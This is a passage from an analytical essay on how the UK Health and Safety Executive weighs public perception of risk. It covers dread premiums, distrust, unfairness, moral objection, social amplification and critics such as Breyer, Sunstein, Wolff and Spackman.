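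The Newcastle experiment cannot test the doubling, because it covered only quick deaths. The citizens' experiment partly supports it. In its model, a death after three to five years of severe suffering scores about 1.5 times as much as a quick death at the same age with nobody to blame. The victim's age and blame also affect the score. A work-related cancer death at 40 to 60 scores 1.84, slightly less than the 1.93 for a fatal accident at work at 17 to 40 (own calculation), because the younger victim's lost years count for more and the employer is to blame in both cases.

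However, the model may understate people's reaction to cancer. Participants compared 10 deaths from work-related cancer with 15 deaths of drivers at fault. When the causes were not named, 73% thought the 10 deaths were worse, and when they were named, 93% did. Participants' written reasons mentioned long suffering and employers' negligence, and none emphasised the word "cancer". This suggests that they were reacting more to familiar facts about the disease than to its name. If so, the premium reflects the value of avoiding suffering, and an analyst who separately counts the value of avoiding the illness would count part of that value twice.

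Delay can offset the doubling, depending on how the analyst treats it. Cancer from a workplace chemical may not appear for decades, and HSE's 2001 discount rates reduced the value of preventing a death by about 2% for every year of delay. If HSE counted the death in the year it occurred, a 20-year delay would reduce the doubled value to about 1.4 times that of preventing an immediate accidental death, and the premium would disappear after about 36 years (own calculation).

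The 2001 framework is still current, so the doubling remains part of HSE's published method. For other causes of death, official practice is closer to the single value that the Newcastle researchers recommended. For example, when the housing department assessed second staircases, it used the standard value and added nothing for the horror of a fire in a tower. A library catalogue entry under the name of Chilton, one of the Newcastle researchers, lists the 2007 research as supplementary guidance to HM Treasury's Green Book, the government's manual for appraising spending. Such guidance does not bind departments.

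Some of the same researchers later examined how the government might put a price on a year of life, in *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2020). If officials valued years of life instead of deaths prevented, preventing a cancer death at 75 would count for less than preventing a fatal accident at 25, and a cancer premium would have to be large to make up the difference.

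### The argument that dread should count

The case for paying more to prevent a dreaded death has four steps:

1. A regulator should value a reduction in risk by what it is worth to the people who benefit.
2. People would give up more to avoid some ways of dying than others, even when the chances are equal.
3. This difference reflects what those deaths are like, and not a mistake about how likely they are.
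4. The regulator should therefore spend more to prevent a dreaded death than an ordinary one.

HSE already accepts the first step by using the VPF, which is based on people's own willingness to pay. A critic could still say that public money should protect everyone equally, however they might die. The Newcastle researchers gave this view some weight, citing equal treatment as a reason for a single value.

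The experiments mostly support the second step. Newcastle participants changed their answers when they learned the causes, and differences in the size of the risks can't explain that. The third step is harder to establish. The researchers gave everyone the risk figures, which should have removed errors about probability, but at least three of the 13 people they interviewed confused the risk to themselves with the risk to the population. One accepted a large increase in his risk of murder because he thought he was unlikely to meet a murderer, although the researchers had already told him his risk.

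Even if all four steps hold, the argument supports only modest extra spending. The dread scores in the table are at most about 3.5 times those for an ordinary accident, and HSE's cancer premium is a factor of 2. Completely removing a rail passenger's 1 in 43 million risk of death per journey would have been worth about 2.3p a journey at a VPF of £1 million, or 4.7p if the VPF were doubled. The second staircase returned 0.34p for every £1 spent, and multiplying the benefit by the dread score for fires in public places would raise this to about 1p. A preference about ways of dying could decide a case where costs and benefits are nearly equal, but they would not normally be nearly equal for this staircase rule or for a ban on a useful activity.

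#### Fear as a harm in itself

Fear can also count because it is itself a harm. A person who lies awake worrying about an explosion at a nearby plant is worse off even if the plant never explodes. This harm depends on how many people are afraid and how badly, so it can be large even when the expected number of deaths is close to zero. If a million people would each pay £5 a year to be free of such a worry, relieving it would be worth £5 million a year, the same as preventing five deaths a year at a VPF of £1 million.

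This argument holds even if the fear is unreasonable, but the regulator must show that a precaution would relieve it. A stronger valve inside a chemical plant may prevent an explosion but relieve no fear, because the neighbours never hear of it. A visible inspection may calm them even if it makes the plant little safer, or it may remind them of the danger. If information would calm people at less cost than a precaution, the argument supports informing them. The regulator must also avoid counting the same fear twice, since the amount people say they would pay for a safer journey may already include the value of relief from worry.

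Neither experiment measured this harm. Participants compared risks and deaths, but were not asked how anxious they were or how much a safety measure would comfort them. The housing department calculated that each resident would need to value a second staircase at £136 a year. That is a better starting point, because researchers could ask residents whether they do.

#### Fear as a mistake about probability

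If people fear a hazard because they greatly overestimate its likelihood, the argument from preference fails at its third step, since they would presumably want less protection if they knew the true figure. The regulator should use its best estimate of the risk and explain it. Only the distress itself could justify extra spending, and only if explanation had failed to relieve it.

Such a mistake can be hard to identify. The Americans who expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year for nuclear power gave estimates far above the Reactor Safety Study's figure of 3,300. But that figure covered only early deaths, so someone who also counted later cancers was estimating something different. It was also an estimate for an accident much worse than any that engineers had seen at an American reactor. A gap between public and expert estimates is a good reason to check both.

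The value people placed on rail safety rose after the Ladbroke Grove crash, perhaps because the coverage gave them a clearer idea of what it is like to die in a burning train, made them anxious about their daily journey, or led them to think crashes more common than they are. A clearer idea of the death would justify a higher value for preventing it, but a mistaken idea of how often trains crash would not. The valuation surveys recorded only the total change, not how much each of these contributed.

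## Distrust, unfairness and moral objection as grounds

People can object to a hazard without fearing it. They may think the company running it is careless, see that the danger falls on people who gain nothing from it, or believe that nobody should do the activity at all. HSE's framework allows for all three objections to some extent, and each supports a different kind of action.

### Distrust as evidence that controls will fail

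Under HSE's rules, one reason to consider a ban is that most people doubt whether duty-holders will always follow the controls. This doubt is relevant to the actual risk, because an estimate that assumes the operator keeps every safeguard working can understate the plant's risk even if it is accurate about the equipment.

Suppose a plant's nearest neighbour has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being killed each year while the operator maintains the safeguards, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it neglects them. If the operator neglects them 1% of the time, the neighbour's risk is about 1 in 91,000, or 11 times the official estimate. If it neglects them 10% of the time, the risk is about 1 in 9,900, just over HSE's limit for the public. Neighbours who suspect poor maintenance may accept the engineering analysis and still have good reason to reject the estimate.

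HSE applies the same reasoning when the doubts come from experts. One of its examples is 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that turns easily from solid to vapour, so exposure is very hard to control. Regulations banned its manufacture and use in 1967.

The public's doubts deserve most weight when people have seen the operator at work. Employees know whether the guard is usually off the machine, and tenants know whether anyone has checked the boiler. Trust can also rest on what people have seen. In 2012 the psychologist Nick Pidgeon of Cardiff University gave evidence for *Devil's bargain?*, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report on energy risks and the public. He said his research had found that HSE was quite well known and that people thought it expert and on their side, partly because they had watched its inspectors come into workplaces over many years and sort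 things out.

Pidgeon told the MPs that distrust was the most important influence on how the British public saw nuclear power, because people are unlikely to believe that a risk is managed safely if they do not trust those managing it. Greenpeace, which campaigns against nuclear power, argued that people cannot sense radiation and so have to rely on institutions. If those institutions seem secretive or unreliable, it said, the public would be "irrational not to be risk-averse". This is a fair point despite Greenpeace's interest in making it, because people who cannot check a hazard themselves have to judge it mostly by the conduct of those in charge.

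However, few people know directly how a reactor is run, so their distrust may be weak evidence about its safety. Mark Henderson, a former science editor of *The Times*, told the Science and Technology Committee that people claim to distrust the media and to trust their family and friends, who get much of their information from the media. The distrust of a thousand people may therefore come from one news story, and a survey that counted them separately would exaggerate the evidence. The accident record also gives some support to the industry. The nuclear regulator's comparison, which the committee cited, covered immediate deaths from major accidents outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It gave 0.048 deaths per gigawatt-year for nuclear power and 0.597 for coal, excluding China. The figures leave out later deaths from radiation, which are hard to estimate, and deaths from air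 pollution, which are far more numerous.

A regulator can treat distrust as an allegation to investigate. Inspection reports, prosecutions, near misses and complaints from staff may show whether it is justified. If it is, the best remedies are those that depend less on the operator's good behaviour. HSE favours "inherently safer" designs partly because they reduce reliance on procedures that people must follow. It says its inspectors would not have licensed the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, in which a loss of cooling water could speed up the nuclear reaction. If the investigation finds nothing wrong, the regulator has no evidence of a higher risk, although people may go on distrusting the operator.

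### Distrust as a cost to institutions

HSE also treats the loss of public confidence after an accident as a harm in itself, whether or not the distrust is justified. Confidence can fall even when an accident does little harm to health. At Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, part of a reactor core melted, but investigators concluded that the radiation released had negligible effects on health. The public received conflicting information, and confidence in nuclear energy fell sharply.

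A rule that a regulator makes to prevent this kind of loss can be criticised for protecting the regulator at other people's expense. In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Wolff explains why a regulator might be tempted to do this. A safety regulator cannot tell firms to give their safety budgets to the health service, and it suffers when people die in the area it regulates. It will therefore want as few deaths as possible there, even if the money would save more lives elsewhere. Wolff calls this attitude "not on my watch". He accepts that heavy spending may be a rational way to protect a reputation, but he does not say that this is a good enough reason to spend the money.

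HSE's defence is that people need a regulator they can believe. Someone who has stopped trusting the regulator may ignore a sound warning or refuse something safe and useful. Either would harm the public, but to justify a new rule this way, a regulator would have to show that the rule would restore trust, which is difficult.

The evidence on nuclear power suggests that stricter precautions are often the wrong remedy for distrust, because trust depends on whether people think an institution is impartial as well as competent. Pidgeon said that the public trusted independent scientists most, with government scientists in the middle and industry towards the bottom. The Science and Technology Committee concluded that the government's support for nuclear power made it hard for people to trust it as an impartial source. Charles Hendry, then the energy minister, told the committee that the assessment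 of new reactors should take place at arm's length from his department. Separating the regulator from the government's energy policy costs operators little and, unlike a thicker containment wall, deals with the cause of the distrust.

Rules meant to reassure people can annoy them. *Il/legitimate risks?*, a history of workplace safety and the British public from about 1960 to 2015, describes a "popular climate of antipathy" towards safety regulation in the last 20 years of that period, with a media narrative of "health and safety gone mad". Rules made for reassurance may not be the main cause of this antipathy, but a regulator that keeps adding precautions people think pointless may lose the public's confidence.

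Regulators may also have less public confidence to lose than HSE supposes. Andrew Bloodworth of the British Geological Survey told the MPs that people did not know regulators existed, and the head of the nuclear regulator said his organisation was not well known to the general public. Pidgeon's finding about HSE is different, probably because its inspectors visit ordinary workplaces. After a nuclear accident, the public might be angry mostly with the operator and the government.

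Distrust does not always lead people to reject an activity. In a YouGov poll after the 2011 Fukushima accident, 47% of people supported new nuclear power stations to replace old ones and 28% opposed them. The energy company EDF commissioned the poll, but Pidgeon also found support, which he described as reluctant and driven by worry about climate change. HSE's idea of tolerating a risk requires confidence that the risk is being controlled. People who support nuclear power without trusting those who run it see its benefits but lack that confidence.

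### Unfairness

Some people, such as the neighbours of a waste site or the generations after them, run a risk mainly for the benefit of others. HSE notes that a hazard with a low average risk can make society very concerned if it unfairly affects the young, the elderly or other vulnerable people.

Average risk does not measure how fairly a risk is shared. Suppose that a power station serves 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 live beside it. One design would give every customer a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death each year. Another would give the neighbours a 1 in 20,000 chance and everyone else none. Both designs would cause one death a year on average, an average risk of 1 in 1,000,000. A cost-benefit analysis that valued preventing a death at £1 million would put the yearly harm at £1 million in either case, but under the second design the neighbours would bear all the risk for electricity that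 everyone uses.

HSE's limit on individual risk is meant to protect people in the neighbours' position, but it would not help here, because their risk of 1 in 20,000 is half the limit of 1 in 10,000. The operator would still have to take reasonably practicable precautions, but in deciding what is practicable it would value a neighbour's death the same as any other.

The limit also applies to each activity separately. If five plants each exposed the same neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 risk, every plant would be within the limit, but the neighbours' total risk would be 1 in 4,000, or 2.5 times the limit. HSE roughly allows for benefit by setting a limit for the public ten times stricter than the one for workers, who are paid. But the public limit is the same whether or not someone gets cheap electricity from the plant.

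Wolff's *What is the value of preventing a fatality?* gives another reason to consider how risk is shared. Many people might play Russian roulette for a small payment, say £1, if the gun had one bullet and two million chambers. If the value of a risk rose in proportion to its size, the same people should accept £1 million to play with a two-chamber gun, with a one-in-two chance of death. Wolff finds it hard to call them irrational for refusing. A VPF based on small risks may therefore understate the harm of concentrating a large risk on a few people. This matters little at a risk of 1 in 20,000, but it could matter a great deal for a group facing something like 1 in 100.

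Children do not choose where they live. HSE partly allows for this through its hypothetical child beside a nuclear site, and through different criteria for proposals to build a school or hospital near a chemical plant. People not yet born have less protection in HSE's calculations. At the discount rates HSE used in 2001, a death in 100 years' time counts for about 15% as much as a death now, and a death in 300 years for about 0.3% (own calculation), so a waste store that would kill people only in the distant future would look almost harmless.

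#### Is compensation a better answer?

Some people will always live closer to a power station than others, and trying to even out the risk can lead to more deaths overall. If the same money could prevent either ten deaths across a region or three among a plant's neighbours, spending it on the neighbours for the sake of fairness would mean seven more deaths. It might be better to spend the money where it saves most lives and compensate the neighbours in another way. The Science and Technology Committee noted that people near nuclear sites weigh the risks against local benefits such as jobs and better transport. If they know the risk and think the exchange worthwhile, fairness gives the regulator little reason to ask for more protection.

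This is a strong argument where adults can bargain or move away, but it fails for a child, for a tenant whose landlord keeps the money saved on gas checks, and for someone born in 2200. The firm cannot make an agreement with future people, and money paid to a household or a council may never benefit its children. Reducing the risk is often the only benefit sure to reach these groups.

Unfairness therefore justifies some extra protection for people who cannot consent or be compensated, but it doesn't determine how much. HSE said in 2001 that techniques for taking such values into account were at an early stage, and it gave no figure for how many deaths elsewhere would be too many to accept for a fairer distribution. Critics had also complained to HSE that officials used risk assessments capriciously, for example to justify an unpopular development in one area but not in another. A regulator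 could answer part of that complaint by publishing who bears the risk and who benefits, as well as the total risk.

### Wolff on railway safety, blame and shame

Wolff's work on these questions began with *Railway safety and the ethics of the tolerability of risk*, a project that the rail industry's safety body ran in 2001 and 2002. The project examined why people seemed to regard rail travel as safe yet expected large investments to make it safer. Wolff wrote a report under the same title and developed the ideas in his 2006 paper.

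He begins with the case against the spending. Over the previous decade, about six passengers a year had died in railway accidents, compared with about 3,500 people a year on the roads. When researchers asked around 1,000 people to guess the number of passenger deaths, the average answer was 99, even after they removed the most extreme guesses. Equipment to stop trains that pass red signals had cost about £585 million, or £5 million to £20 million for each life saved, which is 5 to 20 times the VPF. A more complete system, then under discussion, would have cost at least £3.6 billion, and even its defenders admitted that this was nearly £100 million for each passenger's life saved.

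Railway safety measures can increase the number of deaths. After a broken rail derailed a train at Hatfield in 2000 and killed four people, the industry imposed speed restrictions across the network. Services became so unreliable that many passengers drove instead, which may have caused five extra road deaths in the first month. Wolff warns that the figure of five is an estimate with no clear source.

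He uses the term "irrationality argument" for the claim that such spending is irrational because the money could save more lives elsewhere. He thinks the claim follows only if the sole purpose of safety policy is to reduce risk as cheaply as possible, and that people may have other purposes.

One of these purposes depends on how a death comes about. A fatal house fire might be caused by a rodent gnawing through a cable, an electrician's poor work, or arson. The victims suffer equally in each case, but a society might reasonably give priority to preventing arson, even if regular wiring checks would save more lives for the same money. Governments already do something like this. Wolff doubts that their spending on preventing murder and terrorism could be justified at £1 million for each life saved.

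He suggests that people think malice is worse than accident, and that they also want to remove the uncertainty malice creates, because nobody can work out from past figures what an arsonist will do next. Distrust deserves to be taken seriously as evidence for a similar reason. A firm that ignores its own safety rules is also unpredictable, so its past accident rate may be a poor guide to its future risk.

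Wolff compares two imaginary railway accidents to show that fear cannot fully explain how people judge risk. In one, a train derails because of badly maintained track. In the other, a car bursts a tyre, breaks through a fence and lands in front of a train. If the two accidents were equally likely and killed the same number of people, passengers would have no reason to fear one more than the other, but they would blame the railway far more for the first. He concludes that any account of these judgments must include the cause of a risk as a separate factor from its harm and probability. This could also solve the industry's puzzle, because passengers may feel safe on trains and still be angry about a neglected track.

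Wolff says that people can also feel ashamed of an accident when they identify with whoever is responsible, for example because the company belongs to the nation, the regulator acts on their behalf, or they elected the government. This is a more sympathetic account of what HSE calls lost confidence, because it starts from citizens' feelings about their country rather than the regulator's standing.

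Blame and shame are still weak reasons to make a railway safer than it would otherwise need to be. The authorities can punish a negligent company without charging passengers for new equipment, and Wolff says his own model does not assume that safety spending is the only response. He also thinks it crude to account for public concern by multiplying the VPF, as the rail industry had done for accidents that kill several people, when nobody agrees on what "societal concern" means.

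In the 2006 paper, Wolff does not clearly accept distrust, unfairness or moral objection as grounds for regulating. He takes no view on which public attitudes should guide policy, and allows that saving lives cheaply might turn out to be all that matters. He sets aside distribution and the treatment of vulnerable groups, though he calls the latter a serious and important issue. Of the three grounds, he comes closest to accepting unfairness, since in *Risk and the regulation of new technologies* (2021) he criticises simple cost-benefit analysis for ignoring how benefits and costs are distributed. In the 2006 paper he mentions distrust mainly to explain why public information campaigns fail. The outrage he describes there is about how a risk arises, so it differs from a moral objection to an activity however safely people do it.

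### Moral objection and the role of Parliament

Making an activity safer will not persuade someone who thinks it is wrong in itself. HSE's principles allow for such objections. HSE does not accept that an activity may go ahead simply because measures are available to control its risks, and it says that good decisions reflect the ethical preferences of society at large.

The argument for acting on moral objections is that the law already rules out some things without weighing their costs and benefits. The ban on employing under-18s in certain lead work seems to rest on a moral judgement of this kind. But people's moral views conflict, and a regulator that acted on one group's objection would be imposing it on everyone else. Almost any new technology offends somebody, and HSE's inspectors and scientists have no special ability to say who is right. HSE is also unelected, so it usually leaves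 such questions to Parliament, as it did with the benefits of nuclear power.

As noted earlier, HSE's rule on bans allows it to act on widespread doubt about whether anyone should run a risk at all, which makes it difficult to separate the objections HSE should deal with from those that belong to Parliament. One possible test is whether the objection would remain if the activity carried no risk. If lead were harmless, hardly anyone would mind a 17-year-old working with it. That objection is about who should run a risk, and HSE was right to deal with it. Some objections to nuclear power would remain, such as its historical link with nuclear weapons. Pidgeon also told the Science and Technology Committee that people consider what kind of society and organisation they would need to keep a technology safe. These are questions about how people want to live, and they belong to Parliament. HSE does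 not state this test, but it fits most of HSE's examples.

When politicians decided the future of nuclear power in Germany, they changed course twice. In 2000 the government set a timetable for closing the country's reactors, and in 2010 it extended their lives. After Fukushima, Chancellor Angela Merkel set up an Ethics Commission to consider the technical and ethical aspects of nuclear energy, and the government went back to closing the reactors. The commission wrote that the risks had not changed since the accident but that people's perception of them had.

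Ortwin Renn, a member of the commission, told the British MPs that about 65% of Germans had wanted to phase out nuclear power even before the accident. On that evidence, the 2011 decision brought policy back into line with settled opinion after the 2010 extension had departed from it, and was not the kind of passing reaction that HSE warns regulators against. An elected government could make that choice and answer for it to voters, which a safety regulator could not.

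Leaving a question to Parliament disadvantages those who object, because Parliament may never debate it and the activity meanwhile continues under safety rules that can look like official approval. HSE cannot force a debate, but it can say plainly that it has judged only the safeguards. It can also report moral objections from consultations to ministers, instead of treating them as misunderstandings of the risk.

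### Genetic modification as a test

Genetic modification raises all of these objections at once. Suppose a laboratory near a town wants to work with modified bacteria, and three residents object. One thinks the staff are careless. Another thinks the town would bear the danger of an escape while a distant company took the profits. The third believes scientists should not alter living things.

HSE can deal fully with the first objection. Its inspectors can check whether the laboratory follows the principles in the 2000 Regulations on contained use, and demand changes if it does not. HSE can deal with part of the second, because better containment reduces the danger to the town, though the company still keeps the profits. Containment would not satisfy the third resident, who would object even if nothing could ever escape from the laboratory. If HSE closed the laboratory for that reason, it would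 be using safety powers for another purpose. HSE and the Commission avoided doing this with a European directive on working time, which included paid annual leave. They were not convinced that all of the directive was mainly about health and safety, and agreed with ministers not to implement it under the 1974 Act.

Parliament was not free to decide everything that HSE left to it, because in 2001 European directives took precedence over national law, and the contained use rules came from a directive. European governments had already assumed that laboratories might use modified organisms when they regulated how laboratories should contain them. A British MP who shared the third resident's view could have argued for a ban, but Parliament could not have passed one without regard to European law.

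Responsibility for releasing modified organisms into the environment is harder to divide between the two bodies. HSE says that such a release might be irreversible and that only international action could control the risks effectively. Someone may accept that harm is very unlikely and still think no benefit justifies even a small chance of irreversible change. This objection would disappear if the risk did, so by the test above it falls within the scope of safety regulation. But a microbiologist can estimate only how likely the organism is to spread and what it might do. Deciding whether a better crop would be worth that chance requires a judgement about benefits, and HSE left the same kind of judgement on nuclear power to Parliament.

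## Objections to giving public perception official weight

Dread, distrust, unfairness and moral objection each justify some kind of action in some cases. Some critics think a regulator should give public perception much less weight than HSE's framework allows, or none. They argue that doing so leads to deaths elsewhere, rewards whoever alarms people most and gives officials too much discretion, and that there is no single public whose view could count. An argument that shows public concern is never a proper reason to regulate would defeat this part of the framework. If it shows only that regulators respond to concern badly, they can change how they respond and still treat concern as a reason to act.

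### Lives lost elsewhere

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, an American judge who joined the Supreme Court the next year, described a loop in which public alarm about a hazard prompts Congress to pass strict laws, and regulators who lack firm science make cautious assumptions that lead to very expensive precautions. One of his examples was a polluted site in New Hampshire. After most of the clean-up, a child could have eaten a little of the soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. One company went to court over a further $9.3 million of work, which would have raised the figure to 245 days, although the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer wanted a small group of expert officials, partly shielded from politics, to compare risks across government and direct effort to where it would save most lives.

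In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people who vividly imagine a terrible outcome pay little attention to how unlikely it is. He also pointed out that precautions carry risks of their own, so a government that guards only against the danger people have noticed may expose them to another. He recommended cost-benefit analysis as a check on such mistakes.

In his review for *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, Michael Spackman put the cost of the Train Protection and Warning System at £500 million, or more than £10 million for each death prevented. At £10 million each, the equipment would prevent about 50 deaths. If the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) is £1 million, road schemes that only just passed a cost-benefit analysis would prevent 500 deaths for the same money. Spackman thought well-chosen road schemes might prevent 100 times as many deaths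 as the rail equipment, which would be 5,000. Spending the money on the railway instead of the roads would then prevent roughly 450 to 4,950 fewer deaths (own calculation).

A premium for dread or blame would not close this gap. Spackman doubted that informed public opinion would support valuing a rail death at more than two or three times the standard figure. Even at three times that figure, the 50 rail deaths would count as 150, still far fewer than 500.

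The comparison assumes that someone could have moved the money to other safety measures, which a safety regulator cannot do. Without the rule, the railway might have cut fares, paid its shareholders or asked the government for less subsidy, and only some of that money would have bought safety anywhere. The 450 lives therefore measure what the government could achieve by planning all transport safety together, and they overstate the loss from a single regulator's rule.

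A safety rule can increase deaths even if no money moves between budgets. Spackman describes an American proposal to require airlines to put children under two in safety seats, instead of letting them fly free on a parent's lap. It followed crashes in 1989 and 1994 that each killed a child travelling on a lap. The Federal Aviation Administration had resisted the rule because some parents would drive if they had to buy an extra ticket, and driving is more dangerous. The American doctor Thomas Newman and his colleagues estimated that the rule would increase deaths if more than 5 to 10% of families switched to driving. Even if none did, at $200 a seat it would cost $1.3 billion to prevent one death, the price of about 6.5 million seats (own calculation).

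A congressman asked how many more children had to die to satisfy the agency's "ghoulish cost-benefit ratio". Another doctor replied that the infants who died on the road would also be real, but nobody in aviation would see their photographs. Newman understood why people who had read the testimony about the 1989 crash wanted the rule. He objected to the lack of evidence for it, and was unsure whether it was in the public interest.

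Some economists also argue that any expensive rule causes deaths by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to die younger. This could apply to the second-staircase rule, which made some housing developments unprofitable. But poor health also reduces incomes, so it is hard to estimate how many deaths a given loss of income causes.

Spackman thought analysts should also count the costs of public alarm. A major accident leads to public inquiries, legal fees, lost business and hasty new rules, none of which the 2001 framework mentions as a cost. Suppose these would total £200 million, and a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The safeguard then saves an expected £180,000 a year, on top of the deaths it prevents. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis could include this sum without any special allowance for societal concern.

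As Wolff argued, the cost objection defeats the case for giving public perception official weight only if the sole aim of safety policy is to save lives cheaply. A regulator who accepts another aim should still estimate how many lives will be lost by pursuing it. Breyer's swamp and the infant seats show how easily that number can be too high.

### Amplified fear

Most people learn about hazards such as radiation from other people, so their fear may reflect publicity more than danger. HSE's 2001 text mentions a theory of how this happens, social amplification, which *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) sets out in detail.

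They borrowed the idea from the study of communication. A message passes from a source through a series of transmitters, which the researchers call "stations", and each one strengthens some parts, weakens others and adds something of its own. The stations include the scientists who assess a risk, the regulator, journalists, campaigners, friends and colleagues.

Amplification happens in two stages. In the first, information spreads, and it causes more alarm if there is a lot of it, experts dispute it, it is dramatic, or it calls up powerful images such as a mushroom cloud. In the second, people interpret the information using mental shortcuts, their own values, and the views of groups they belong to. They also consider what the event implies about the future, and may come to shun a place or product.

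People's reactions then have their own effects, which can spread far beyond the original event. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers were at first pleased. But worldwide consumption of the cheese, from every producer, fell by more than 25%.

The same process can make people worry too little. Kasperson and colleagues listed radon in homes, smoking, driving without a seat belt and a natural poison found in peanut butter as dangers the public neglected. Experts can also filter information. In 1984, American regulators assessing the pesticide ethylene dibromide concentrated on exposure through food and groundwater, which worried the public, although they knew that leaded petrol was another significant source.

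#### Is amplified fear mistaken?

Kasperson and colleagues denied that there is a "true" risk that society distorts. They pointed to the Three Mile Island accident, which did little harm to health but devastated the plant's owner, led to stricter regulation and reduced the use of reactors worldwide. An analyst who counted only deaths would have missed nearly all of this harm. They therefore called social amplification a "corrective mechanism" that brings the assessment of a risk closer to its full consequences.

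This argument is partly circular. Much of the harm from Three Mile Island happened because people were alarmed, so that harm cannot show that their alarm was justified. The researchers also wrote that mental shortcuts can cause "distortions and errors", which makes sense only if there is a true level of risk that people can misjudge. They described their model as a framework for further research and had not yet tested it. Part of their funding came from Nevada's Nuclear Waste Project Office. Nevada opposed a federal plan to bury nuclear waste there, so it had an interest in showing that such projects do harm beyond radiation.

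The idea of "signal value" is a better defence of public alarm. The public may learn little from a train crash that kills many people, because people already know how trains crash, while a minor accident at a new kind of plant may be a sign that the experts have misunderstood the plant.

Suppose experts estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident at such a plant each year. A sensible outsider thinks it 90% likely that they are right and 10% likely that the true figure is 1 in 100. An accident then happens within 100 years of operation, adding up the years across all the plants. The chance of this was about 1% if the experts were right and about 63% if they were wrong. The outsider should now think it about 88% likely that the experts were wrong (own calculation), even if the accident hurt nobody. But if she reads the same story in twenty newspapers, she learns nothing more about the risk,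 although Kasperson and colleagues would expect her fear to grow.

The way a fear spreads does not show whether it is justified. Spackman's review includes both justified and unjustified fears. The media amplified early concern that the government was complacent about BSE, but the concern was well founded. In another case, people vandalised a paediatrician's home because they had confused "paediatrician" with "paedophile".

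#### Manufactured fear

Fear may also suit someone's interests. Spackman wrote that organisations often "play the safety card". A monopoly may use safety to justify investment that its customers will pay for, and a union may use it to resist new working practices. He saw some of this in the replacement of old gas mains, one of the cases HSE chose when it launched the 2001 framework, but there was also a real possibility that the pipes would begin to fail faster than anyone could manage. He concluded that a regulator should ignore the motive and examine the evidence, and regretted that nobody had clearly separated motive from evidence in the gas case.

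The Better Regulation Commission, a government advisory body, reported that the alarm over Sudan 1, an illegal dye found in British food, went much further than the danger justified. According to Business Insurance's *Whose risk is it* (2006), the Commission considered the risk negligible at low levels, and other countries made far less of the scare. This contrast suggests that much of the British reaction came from how Britain handled the news rather than from the chemical. The Commission warned that Britain could slip into a "cycle of increased regulation" to satisfy a growing aversion to risk, much like the loop Breyer described.

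Rules meant to reassure people can feed this cycle. The Science and Technology Committee wanted to keep radiation limits based on ALARP because they were key to public confidence, but it acknowledged that exceeding them might pose no risk to anyone. If regulators set a limit far below the harmful level, a harmless breach can lead to alarming news reports. The committee therefore wanted officials to explain the difference between an operating limit and a dangerous dose.

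Amplification is a reason for a regulator to check a fear before acting on it, but it does not refute the idea of responding to public concern. A regulator who discounts fears that publicity has exaggerated should, for the same reason, do more about radon and other dangers that have received too little publicity.

### Whose concern?

The report by Ball and Boehmer-Christiansen began as part of a larger project, which HSE split in two because the researchers' views were incompatible. The other report, *Taking account of societal concerns about risk* (2002), was by John Adams, an early board member of Friends of the Earth, and the anthropologist Michael Thompson. According to HSE's summary, Adams and Thompson thought risk was subjective because it refers to a future that exists only in the imagination. Since groups in society also disagree, on this view there is no single societal concern about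 a hazard.

Spackman's review sets out their argument in more detail. Adams and Thompson divided risks into those that anyone can see, such as climbing a tree, those that people understand with the help of science, such as cholera, and "virtual" risks on which scientists disagree or admit ignorance, such as low-level radiation. They thought people see risks through four different filters:

- individualists prefer to leave matters to free markets;
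- egalitarians, who in this scheme are mainly environmental groups, tend to press for protection;
- hierarchists trust the authorities;
- fatalists expect to have no influence and stay out of the argument.

When the science is inconclusive, as it was for mobile phones, each group can reason sensibly from its own starting point and reach a different answer. More research may not settle the matter soon, and a cost-benefit analysis must adopt some assumptions and exclude others. Adams and Thompson therefore wanted HSE to stop looking for the single best solution and become a "clumsy institution" that listens and responds to every group.

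Spackman thought this advice was sound but almost empty. HSE already consulted widely, and after listening to four groups that disagree, it still has to decide what to do. Adams and Thompson gave it no principles for deciding. They emphasised persuasive stories over measurement, which he thought would favour whichever lobby told the best story. He also complained that they treated climate change as a typical case, when hardly anything HSE regulates is nearly as complicated. His review appeared in a volume otherwise written by economists, some of whose earlier work Adams and Thompson had attacked, so he was not a disinterested critic, but his point about the missing principles stands.

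Disagreement alone does not rule out using public attitudes, because the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) is also an average over people who disagree. One person might pay £2 for a small cut in risk and another £18, and officials use the average, £10. Averaging works when people want different amounts of the same thing, but it fails when they want opposite things. If 500 residents would each pay £40 a year to close a plant and another 500 would each pay £40 a year to keep it open, the average is zero even though all 1,000 care about the outcome.

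Spackman believed that deep conflicts of this kind rarely arise in HSE's work. He pointed to moral views that nearly everyone in Britain shares, for example that children deserve more protection than adults and that safety should not go mainly to those who can pay for it. But he also listed genetically modified crops and nuclear waste among the subjects on which world views conflict, and HSE gave nuclear power and genetic modification as two of its three examples of hazards that typically raise societal concern. The plurality objection is therefore strongest against some of the cases for which HSE designed the term. In those cases it does count against the idea itself, because "society's concern" gives the regulator no single direction to follow, and an elected body has to choose between the groups.

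### Errors or values?

Slovic and others who study risk perception reply to Breyer and Sunstein that the public is often judging something other than the number of deaths. In his 1987 article, Slovic accepted that lay people sometimes lack information, but he thought their idea of risk was richer than the experts' and included legitimate concerns that experts leave out. The 1988 model of amplification, which he helped develop, similarly distinguishes some patterns in public judgement that conflict with formal reasoning from others that reflect features of a risk that technical analysis neglects, such as whether people chose it and whether it is fairly shared.

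In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a critical review of Sunstein's book, Dan Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argued that people tend to believe claims about danger that fit their view of how society should work. Someone who dislikes inequality and distrusts big companies will readily believe that industry is poisoning a river, while someone who admires private enterprise is more likely to doubt it and to worry about what regulation would do to the economy. An apparent mistake about probability may therefore be partly a judgement about power and responsibility. Kahan and colleagues concluded that experts who overrule the public's fears as errors may also be overruling its values without admitting it.

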